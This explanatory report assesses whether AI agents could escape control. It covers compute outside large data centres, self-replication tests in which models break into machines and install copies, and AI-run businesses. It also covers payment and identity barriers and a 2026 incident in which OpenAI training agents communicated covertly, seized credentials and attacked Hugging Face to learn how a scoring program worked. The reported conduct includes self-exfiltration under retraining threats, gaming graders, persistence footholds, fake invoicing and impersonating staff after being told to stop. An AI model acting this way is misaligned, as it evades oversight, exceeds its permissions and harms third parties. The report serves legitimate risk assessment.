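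### How much lies outside the largest data centres

Five American technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rest is spread over dozens of smaller cloud companies and many other owners, including nationally backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own chips. Ownership shows how many organisations would have to cooperate in a search, but not where the chips are, since a large company may also have small sites.

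Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Only 15 per cent are in facilities that Epoch AI has located, but its search covered only large sites, and it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown parties. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

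At 8 to 24 chips per copy, a million chips could hold between 40,000 and 125,000 copies of K3.1 Pro. This upper limit is a poor guide to what an AI could actually get. A chip missing from public data still has an owner, who paid thousands of dollars for it and presumably keeps it busy. The AI would have to rent the chip or take it over, and an owner who lost a whole server would also lose tens of thousands of dollars a month in rent.

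Smaller cloud companies may be the weak point. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) quotes a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that these companies have "limited cybersecurity" and that the next rogue agents will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. A takeover would remove the largest cost in the example above. If the agent also controlled the company's monitoring, the owner might take longer to notice the loss.

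These counts of AI chips exclude gaming cards, which can run smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer. An agent on a gaming computer would draw less power than a kettle, and neither a cloud company nor a model provider could cut it off, though the computer's owner could if they noticed it. If models this small become good enough to keep an agent going, the $63,000 bill will no longer be much of a barrier.

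## Can AI agents copy themselves to other machines?

Cheap hardware helps a runaway AI only if the AI can install a working copy of itself there. By May 2026, several AI agents had done this in tests against deliberately vulnerable machines, and some of their copies had made further copies. It was still unknown whether an agent could do the same against defended systems and keep its copies running for weeks.

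### The 2023 definition

Systematic testing began in 2023, when the evaluation organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the ability the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

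1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
2. use money or other resources to get more computing power;
3. install its own weights and agent software on new systems, and improve itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights from the developer off the list, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen them. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. The researchers were mainly worried about the number of copies. Once a system can do all four things, anyone estimating its risk has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years.

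In 2023, every AI agent would have failed a test of replicating in the real world, so Kinniment and colleagues wrote 12 easier tasks. The easiest was to find a password on a disk, and one of the hardest was to download a small model and retrain it to handle longer texts. They chose tasks with different obstacles so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. If every task had depended on the same missing skill, all the scores would have jumped together without warning when a model acquired it.

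The four agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced a sensible plan and carried out many of its steps, then failed when something unexpected came up. In one of the harder tasks, an agent researched a stranger with the same name as the person it was supposed to look up. Kinniment and colleagues judged these agents far from capable of replicating in the wild, but they didn't think their tests could rule out that ability in the next generation of models.

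### Rising scores on separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests the skills separately, with 20 evaluations called RepliBench. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on the new machine and keep access to it. One plausible reason is that buying computing power resembles the web tasks that developers train agents to do, while installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine takes a lot of troubleshooting.

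The institute thought that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several of these stages in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. A real agent could improve its odds by retrying failed stages, but each failure would give people another chance to spot it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, similarly concluded that loss of control would require an AI to combine many abilities over long periods in real environments, which systems of the time could not do.

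These scores measure what an agent can do when someone tells it to. The institute had seen no model try to replicate unprompted. Other researchers have provoked attempts, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these experiments. In one, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when the researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5 per cent. Both experiments gave the model a reason to copy itself and an easy opportunity, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often it would in ordinary use.

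### Complete copies in 2026

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Earlier researchers had got an open-weight model to copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but they had given it access to the second machine. Palisade's agents had to gain that access themselves.

Each run used a closed network of two simulated machines. The agent ran on one, and the researchers had planted a single security weakness in the other. They instructed the agent to take over the second machine and install a complete model and its agent software there. Palisade counted the run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The whole project involved more than 1,000 runs, and the table shows the results against the first target.

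| Model that acted | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
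| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers don't release their weights, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Even in its 29 successful runs, Opus 4.6 didn't replicate itself in the strict sense. It left behind a weaker model, which copied itself only 19 per cent of the time. A renting agent that did this would set up a self-hosting agent less capable than itself.

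The percentages are uncertain because the number of runs is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6 and about 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4. The improvement over nine months is far too large to be chance. There are too few runs to tell whether Qwen3.6-27B is as good at this as GPT-5.4, although both scored 33 per cent.

Nearly all of the improvement was in getting a copy working after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs, Opus 4.5 in all 37 that it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6 in 35 out of 36. In 2025 the UK institute had found models weak at installation, among other stages, but by early 2026 one family of models had largely overcome that weakness, at least on an easy target.

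Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as its much larger relative, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and is small enough to run on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least eight newer chips, so an agent that accepted a less capable model would have many more machines to choose from.

### From one copy to a growing population

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one instruction. Without further help, it set up a copy in the United States, which set up another in Finland, which set up a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

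In a separate series of laboratory runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the first link of a chain, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Each link had a different target, so the decline may have more to do with the targets than with damage to the copies. Air and colleagues found that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities.

For a population of copies to grow, each copy must set up more than one working successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If a third of attempts succeed, copies that each make one attempt leave an average of 0.33 successors and the population soon dies out, but with ten attempts each they leave 3.3 and it grows quickly. Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that went unnoticed for a day would have time for ten attempts. Even a low success rate could then be enough, if the agent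 could find ten suitable targets.

Air and colleagues believe that the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably a shortage of suitable machines. Each machine must have a powerful enough graphics processor, be reachable over the internet and have a weakness that the agent can exploit. Their tests didn't measure how well an agent could find such machines, because the instructions named the target. The calculation above assumes that every target is equally easy, but an agent would run out of easy targets and its success rate would fall.

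Household devices could give a self-copying AI many more targets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic with small models on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only larger models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, completed the whole process, and they did so in simplified tests.

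In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought replicators of this sort might be possible soon afterwards. The replicators would spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If they doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month. Officials would have no central server to shut down, and would have to deal with many device owners who didn't know anything was wrong. But these replicators could be very hard to stop without being very capable, because each copy would be a small model on a weak processor.

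A hosted model could in theory reproduce without copying its weights, by teaching a new model to behave as it does. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested this and other ways a language model could produce offspring. Small models could replicate and even evolve, but reproduction by teaching was still technically and economically infeasible for large models. A frontier model would therefore still need a copy of its weights to produce a successor as good as itself.

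### Why success in a test is easier

Palisade's targets were much easier to break into than most real systems. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. Each also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. In a real system, an intruder would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the machine it runs on.

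The headline percentages also exclude every run in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it makes success look more common than it was. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate was 33 per cent excluding refusals but 15 per cent across all runs. Refusals offer limited reassurance, because Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and people who have a model's weights can train it to refuse less often.

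In other respects, the tests may have underestimated the models. Palisade didn't train any of them for the task or adapt the agent software to particular models. Many failures happened because a file transfer took too long or the agent ran out of room in its prompt. Better agent software could probably fix some of these problems without better models.

The largest gap between the tests and reality is time. Palisade's longest chain lasted less than three hours, and nobody tried to interrupt it. A real copy would have to survive restarts, clean-ups and perhaps an owner investigating why the machine had slowed down. A copy on a hijacked machine would avoid identity checks and rent, but only until the owner noticed. A copy on a rented machine would face less risk from the owner, but it would need an identity that the rental company accepted and enough money to keep paying the bills. RepliBench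 includes simplified identity checks and purchases, while Palisade's tests include neither, so an agent could do well on both sets of tests without ever having kept a real account open for a month.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviews the evidence on systems available up to mid-2025 and judges loss of control "weakly plausible", partly because many of the warning signs came from artificial settings. The same objection applies to Palisade's later results. But the review's cut-off predates Opus 4.6, so its verdict probably understates what agents could do by the time it was published.

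### How companies changed their rules

Replication was once one of the abilities that would require Anthropic to adopt ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment measures. The company set this trigger in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to *Responsible Scaling*, by the policy think tank IAPS, a model met the original threshold if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten attempts. IAPS thought this threshold was hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

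Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" in October 2024. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic must then test further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but reaching the checkpoint doesn't automatically require it to apply them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the original trigger was an attempt to set some threshold while the company learned more about the threats. Anthropic had since concluded that replication, at the levels it first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". It still described the checkpoint as a step towards systems that might earn money and spend it on running copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations".

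Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, released in February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic (2026) calls that version a comprehensive rewrite, under which it publishes reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Those reports could still discuss replication. Anthropic's choices also have influence beyond the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

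OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously tracked replication as part of a broader category called model autonomy, and a high enough score could hold up a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moves it to a list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't use to decide whether to release a model. To return to the tracked list, a risk has to meet five criteria:

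- there is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- tests can measure the ability;
- the harm would in fact be that severe;
- the harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

In its framework, OpenAI counts replication as a separate risk only if it would cause severe harm without help from any ability that the company already tracks, such as hacking. OpenAI wrote that its account of how replication would lead to such harm was "not yet sufficiently mature".

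The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that a company is bound to fail if it defends only against dangers it can describe in detail, particularly with autonomous replication, which he thinks OpenAI should track at the top level. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* similarly criticizes the 2024 policy for dealing only with security, when the earlier version had aimed at containment, which covers a model copying itself out as well as a thief stealing it. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though critical in other respects, welcomes the new research categories.

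Anthropic had good grounds to abandon its original trigger, because a model that passes half of a list of simplified tasks once in ten tries isn't an emergency. But the critics have the better argument about what should have replaced it, because replication makes every other harm harder to end. A company that assesses hacking and replication separately could decide that neither would be catastrophic alone and miss the danger of the two together. Palisade's tests combined these two abilities, and success rates rose sharply while the companies were giving replication less weight.

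Even the strictest version of either policy would have applied only to the company that wrote it. In Palisade's tests, all the models that copied their own weights were made by Alibaba.

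## Could it pay its own way?

An inside agent has no bills, because its developer pays for the chips and electricity. Once outside, an agent that rents access to a model for a light workload owes the provider perhaps $900 a month, and one that runs its own copy of a leading open-weight model owes $50,000 to $110,000 a month.

In 2026, two small companies gave AI agents real money and accounts and told them to make a profit on the open internet. Every one of those agents lost money, even though agents in general got much better over the same period at doing paid work to a professional standard.

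### Three days on the open internet

The newest trial began on 30 November 2026. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that lets AI agents run businesses to see what goes wrong, had three leading models start five businesses each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business got $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and an email address. No human could help the agents. They had to give refunds easily and deliver within 24 hours. They could not write to strangers uninvited or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

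In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Some other businesses found a few customers but lost more than Astra's average. A seller of same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and a site called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177.

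Three days is a short time to run a business, and many human founders would also be losing money by then. The low sales are more informative than the losses, because the agents could set up a website and a payment page within hours but then attracted almost no customers.

An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had far fewer rules. It gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $360 on purchases. Running the models cost another $2,800. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours straight.

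One of the others sent so much unsolicited email that its service providers blocked it, and then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another sent bulk messages to hundreds of job seekers, one of whom complained in public. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone would have paid them. Conduct like this attracts attention quickly, so it would be a poor way for an agent to raise money while trying to stay unnoticed.

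In July the same company had given one agent an existing business, a simple phone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes 24 hours of continuous work. The agent made several legitimate improvements to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with 66 users and no new revenue. Its balance fell from $350 to $250.50, and the rest of the $447 loss in the title is probably the cost of running the model.

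That would put the model's cost at roughly $350 a day. In the September trial, it averaged $133 a day per agent, even though the agents slept a lot. The $900-a-month figure assumes an agent reads ten million tokens a day, but the July agent read 320.7 million. Running an agent hard around the clock on a leading hosted model therefore costs something like $4,000 to $10,000 a month. A cheaper model or more sleep would reduce that, but an agent earns nothing while it sleeps.

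### Shops with people behind the counter

Agents have taken in more money when people supplied the premises. Since April 2026 an agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, with human baristas making the coffee. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the café took more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. Many customers were amused by the AI manager, which probably helped early sales. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took. Ten purchases at $8 each would bring in $80, and the café must also pay for coffee, wages and rent.

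Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna found painters and contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tracks its bank balance better than Andon Labs' earlier agents, which kept buying stock without accounting for how close they were to bankruptcy.

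Customers have been scarce here too. An early count put the shop's total sales at $2,000, about eight days' rent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a September visit by a local reporter, who found no customers and a business "losing money fast". Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses, though it says the staff were content. Backlund's explanation is that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately but may lack some strategic ability needed to make a profit.

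The most encouraging results come from the easiest setting, a small shop in an office. In mid-2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one from a fridge in the company's lunchroom. The model was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them metal cubes below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, perhaps because it was the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses.

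This shop's customers worked in the building, so it never had to find them. People also stocked its shelves and rescued it from bad deals. They approved every purchase, because Anthropic gave it no way to pay suppliers by itself. Even with this help, customers could ruin it if they wanted to. When Anthropic lent a version to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters got it to give away its entire stock.

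Sales were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put the total from seven AI-run vending machines at a little over $14,000. Even if all of that had been profit, it would have covered about a week's rent on a server for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that agents had since improved so much at running the vending machine that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He has an interest in saying so, because Andon Labs builds the platform the agents run on. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 in a year in Andon Labs' simulated version of the business, and that even the top models make only a small fraction of that. Even if Petersson is right and an agent could match the human strategy, its earnings for the year would pay for only one month of the server.

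### Paid by the job

Freelance work removes some of these difficulties, because the client has already decided to buy something. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether agents can do such work. It uses 240 real projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis, which freelancers on Upwork had completed for a total of $143,991. The median project paid $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

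When the index came out in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. No other published measure of agents' earning power rose so clearly in 2026. The agents also got larger budgets and a second agent to criticise their drafts, so better models explain only part of the increase.

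Multiplying the pass rate by the price of a project gives the income an agent could expect from each attempt. The table does this for the median price and for the average price, which is about $600 because a few large jobs pull it up. This assumes that expensive jobs are no harder for an agent than cheap ones. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

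| Model | Work accepted | Spending limit per project | Expected income from a $200 project | Expected income from a $600 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $13 | $38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $95 |

An agent that spent its whole budget on every project would lose money in five of the six cases and break even in the sixth. Most attempts cost less than the budget, so the actual results would be better. Fable 5 would make a profit on $600 projects if it spent less than $95 on each. An agent that could recognise which jobs suited it would do better still, since the successes are mostly in a few kinds of work, such as audio editing, logos and reports.

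These calculations leave out much of what makes freelancing hard. Scale Labs excluded projects that involve dealing directly with the client, and no agent had to win the job. Clients would reject about five out of six projects from Fable 5, and a freelancer with that record would soon have no clients. Not every agent delivered honest work, either. GPT-5.5 made a 3D model that was untextured and malformed, and passed off a picture from an image generator as a render of it.

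Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is on real work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

A renting agent with a light workload could cover its $900 monthly bill with five accepted $200 projects, which is feasible if somebody sends it suitable work. A self-hosting agent with a $63,000 server would need about 317 accepted projects a month. That would take roughly 2,000 attempts at Fable 5's pass rate, or 3,800 at Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8's rate is probably the better guide, because the best model an agent can host itself lags behind the best model hosted by others. The agent would then have to attempt about 125 projects a day, and finding that many would be harder than completing them.

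### What criminal revenue shows

An agent that ignored the law could also make money from crime. None of the trials measured how much it could earn that way, but human criminals take in large sums. In 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI. Renting the server in the example above costs about $760,000 a year, so an AI could cover the rent by capturing roughly one part in 22,000 of that amount.

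The total is a poor guide to what any one newcomer would earn. It covers crimes by a great many people, some in large organisations with years of practice, and it counts what victims lost, which is more than criminals kept.

Authorities can sometimes freeze the money if they hear about it early. In 2024 an FBI team that asks banks to halt suspicious transfers froze about two thirds of the $848 million it pursued, but this was only about 3 per cent of all reported losses. Most victims probably notice too late, or pay in a form that banks can't freeze.

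Ransomware, in which criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it secret, leaves a clearer trail because the payments usually go through cryptocurrencies with public ledgers. The tracing firm Chainalysis counted about $1.25 billion in such payments in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. More victims refused to pay, and police had disrupted some of the largest groups. Investigators can't recover a payment just by tracing it, but they can learn which exchange to contact when somebody tries to turn the coins into ordinary money.

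### Who can block a payment

Banks in most countries must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, then monitor it for suspicious transactions. Exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money have similar duties in the United States and the European Union. An AI has no passport and isn't a legal person, so it can't pass these checks as itself. It would need an account in the name of a person or a company.

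An AI could hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, because software can create a wallet by itself. It might be blocked later, when it tried to spend the money with a seller who requires a name. Many payments also use stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a dollar each. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet and have done so at the request of police. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in this way. In either case, someone would first have to work out which wallet belongs to the AI, and they would have little reason to look if it paid only small, ordinary bills.

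Payment companies are making it easier for agents to spend money with permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. The new payment systems mostly tie each payment to a human customer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has the customer sign a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. Each of Stripe's payment tokens for agents works with a single seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, and the customer can cancel it. The prepaid card in Bottleneck Labs' July trial limited spending more crudely, by holding only $100.

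These limits protect customers from an agent that overspends and give investigators a name to start from, but not every system has them. x402, a standard from the exchange Coinbase, lets software pay a website in stablecoins for each request without opening an account with the seller. This removes one chance for the seller to ask who the customer is, although the exchange that supplied the coins may still have asked. Sellers of small services may accept that, but a data centre handing over a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars will probably want more than a wallet address.

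### Is money or identity the bigger obstacle?

One view is that money is the weakest barrier. An agent that rents its server needs little money, and with some initial funds it can start without a shop or reputation. Obtaining money was among the models' strongest skills in the UK institute's simplified replication tests. A single large theft could also replace a steady income, since a million dollars would rent the server for nearly 16 months. The pass rate on freelance work rose sixfold in less than a year, so an argument that relies on agents being bad at earning may not hold for long.

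The opposing view is that income is useless until an agent can turn it into hardware that it keeps, which takes a legal identity. The trials support this view more strongly than they were apparently meant to, because in each one people supplied whatever required a person's name. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease in San Francisco. Luna claimed to have signed it, but the law required a human notary. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that every worker at the Stockholm café formally has a contract with Andon Labs. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster, and did it again under another name after Andon Labs told it to stop.

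How much proof of identity an agent needs depends on what it buys. A few dollars' worth of tokens may require only an email address and a working card, and a provider has little reason to investigate such a small customer. So for a renting agent, money is probably the weaker barrier, though no trial has shown one covering its costs for even a month. A self-hosting agent has to pay about $2,000 a day while it runs, usually under a contract, and the seller, the bank and the exchange each have a chance to ask who is paying. It would face both obstacles, and judging by the evidence from 2026, it would fail to earn enough money before anyone asked it for identification.

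The identity argument has two gaps. An AI running on a hijacked machine doesn't have to pay rent or prove its identity. An agent that already works for a real company, like the one in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, can rely on the identity checks its employer passed years earlier. The company keeps paying the agent's bills on time until someone in the accounts department questions them.

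## What did AI agents gain access to in the incidents of 2026?

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached the systems of real companies. Without permission, they mainly gained other people's credentials and the use of other people's servers. The organisations testing them supplied the computers and models they ran on, so the agents didn't have to pay for these. No developer reported an agent copying out its own weights, so the agents still depended on models that somebody could switch off.

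### Hugging Face

The largest incident started inside OpenAI. In May, agents in training discovered they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server, and one created a lasting user account there, according to OpenAI's technical report.

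OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the notes and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to a test but advised no need to stop it. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up an empty replacement. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

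Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following days for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

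On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that people had left publicly exposed, and posted them for the other agents. By 13 July agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Outside Hugging Face, they had taken over a customer's workspace on the cloud service Modal and were storing files in a user's account at another, unnamed company.

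The attack lost most of its force before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' software had ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of those noticed that their credentials had stopped working and waited for access to come back.

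Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July its investigators realised that the attack had probably come from OpenAI.

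OpenAI used software that reads models' written reasoning and alerts staff to bad behaviour to monitor most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the August version, which was in use when OpenAI already knew what to look for, so the July version might have done worse. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

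### Footholds that outlived the agents

On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Within three days, it had reportedly shut down all work on the research model and closely related models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July, nine days after the cleanup, even though it controlled the systems these models ran on.

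The agents had made themselves harder to remove by leaving behind key material that later agents could use, even if none of the original agents were still running. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents based on a different model found this material in the shared server and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need a hidden program that had survived the clean-up earlier in the month, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted.

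Something similar may explain why the message board came back so quickly. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but the agents that built the new board ran on a model trained while the old board was in use. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to this model, and suspects that the habit grew out of teaching agents to work in teams. Replacing a server would not remove a habit learned in training, because the habit is stored in the model's weights.

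### What the agents wanted

The test, called ExploitGym, contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and some of them probably have no solution. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents worked out how to produce a correct answer without doing the task, but they believed that a scoring program would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

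Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these agents, 97 cited the scoring program, 89 hoped to find solutions or other agents' transcripts in private datasets, and 66 had a more general interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. The software also picked one main reason for each agent, which was the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they thought those two motives were often hard to tell apart.

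The agents' willingness to risk their own runs also counts against the idea that they wanted independence. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their run and make them fail their task, because the results might help the other agents. An agent that cared most about staying in operation would have refused. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, but went ahead after reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero.

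### Altered records

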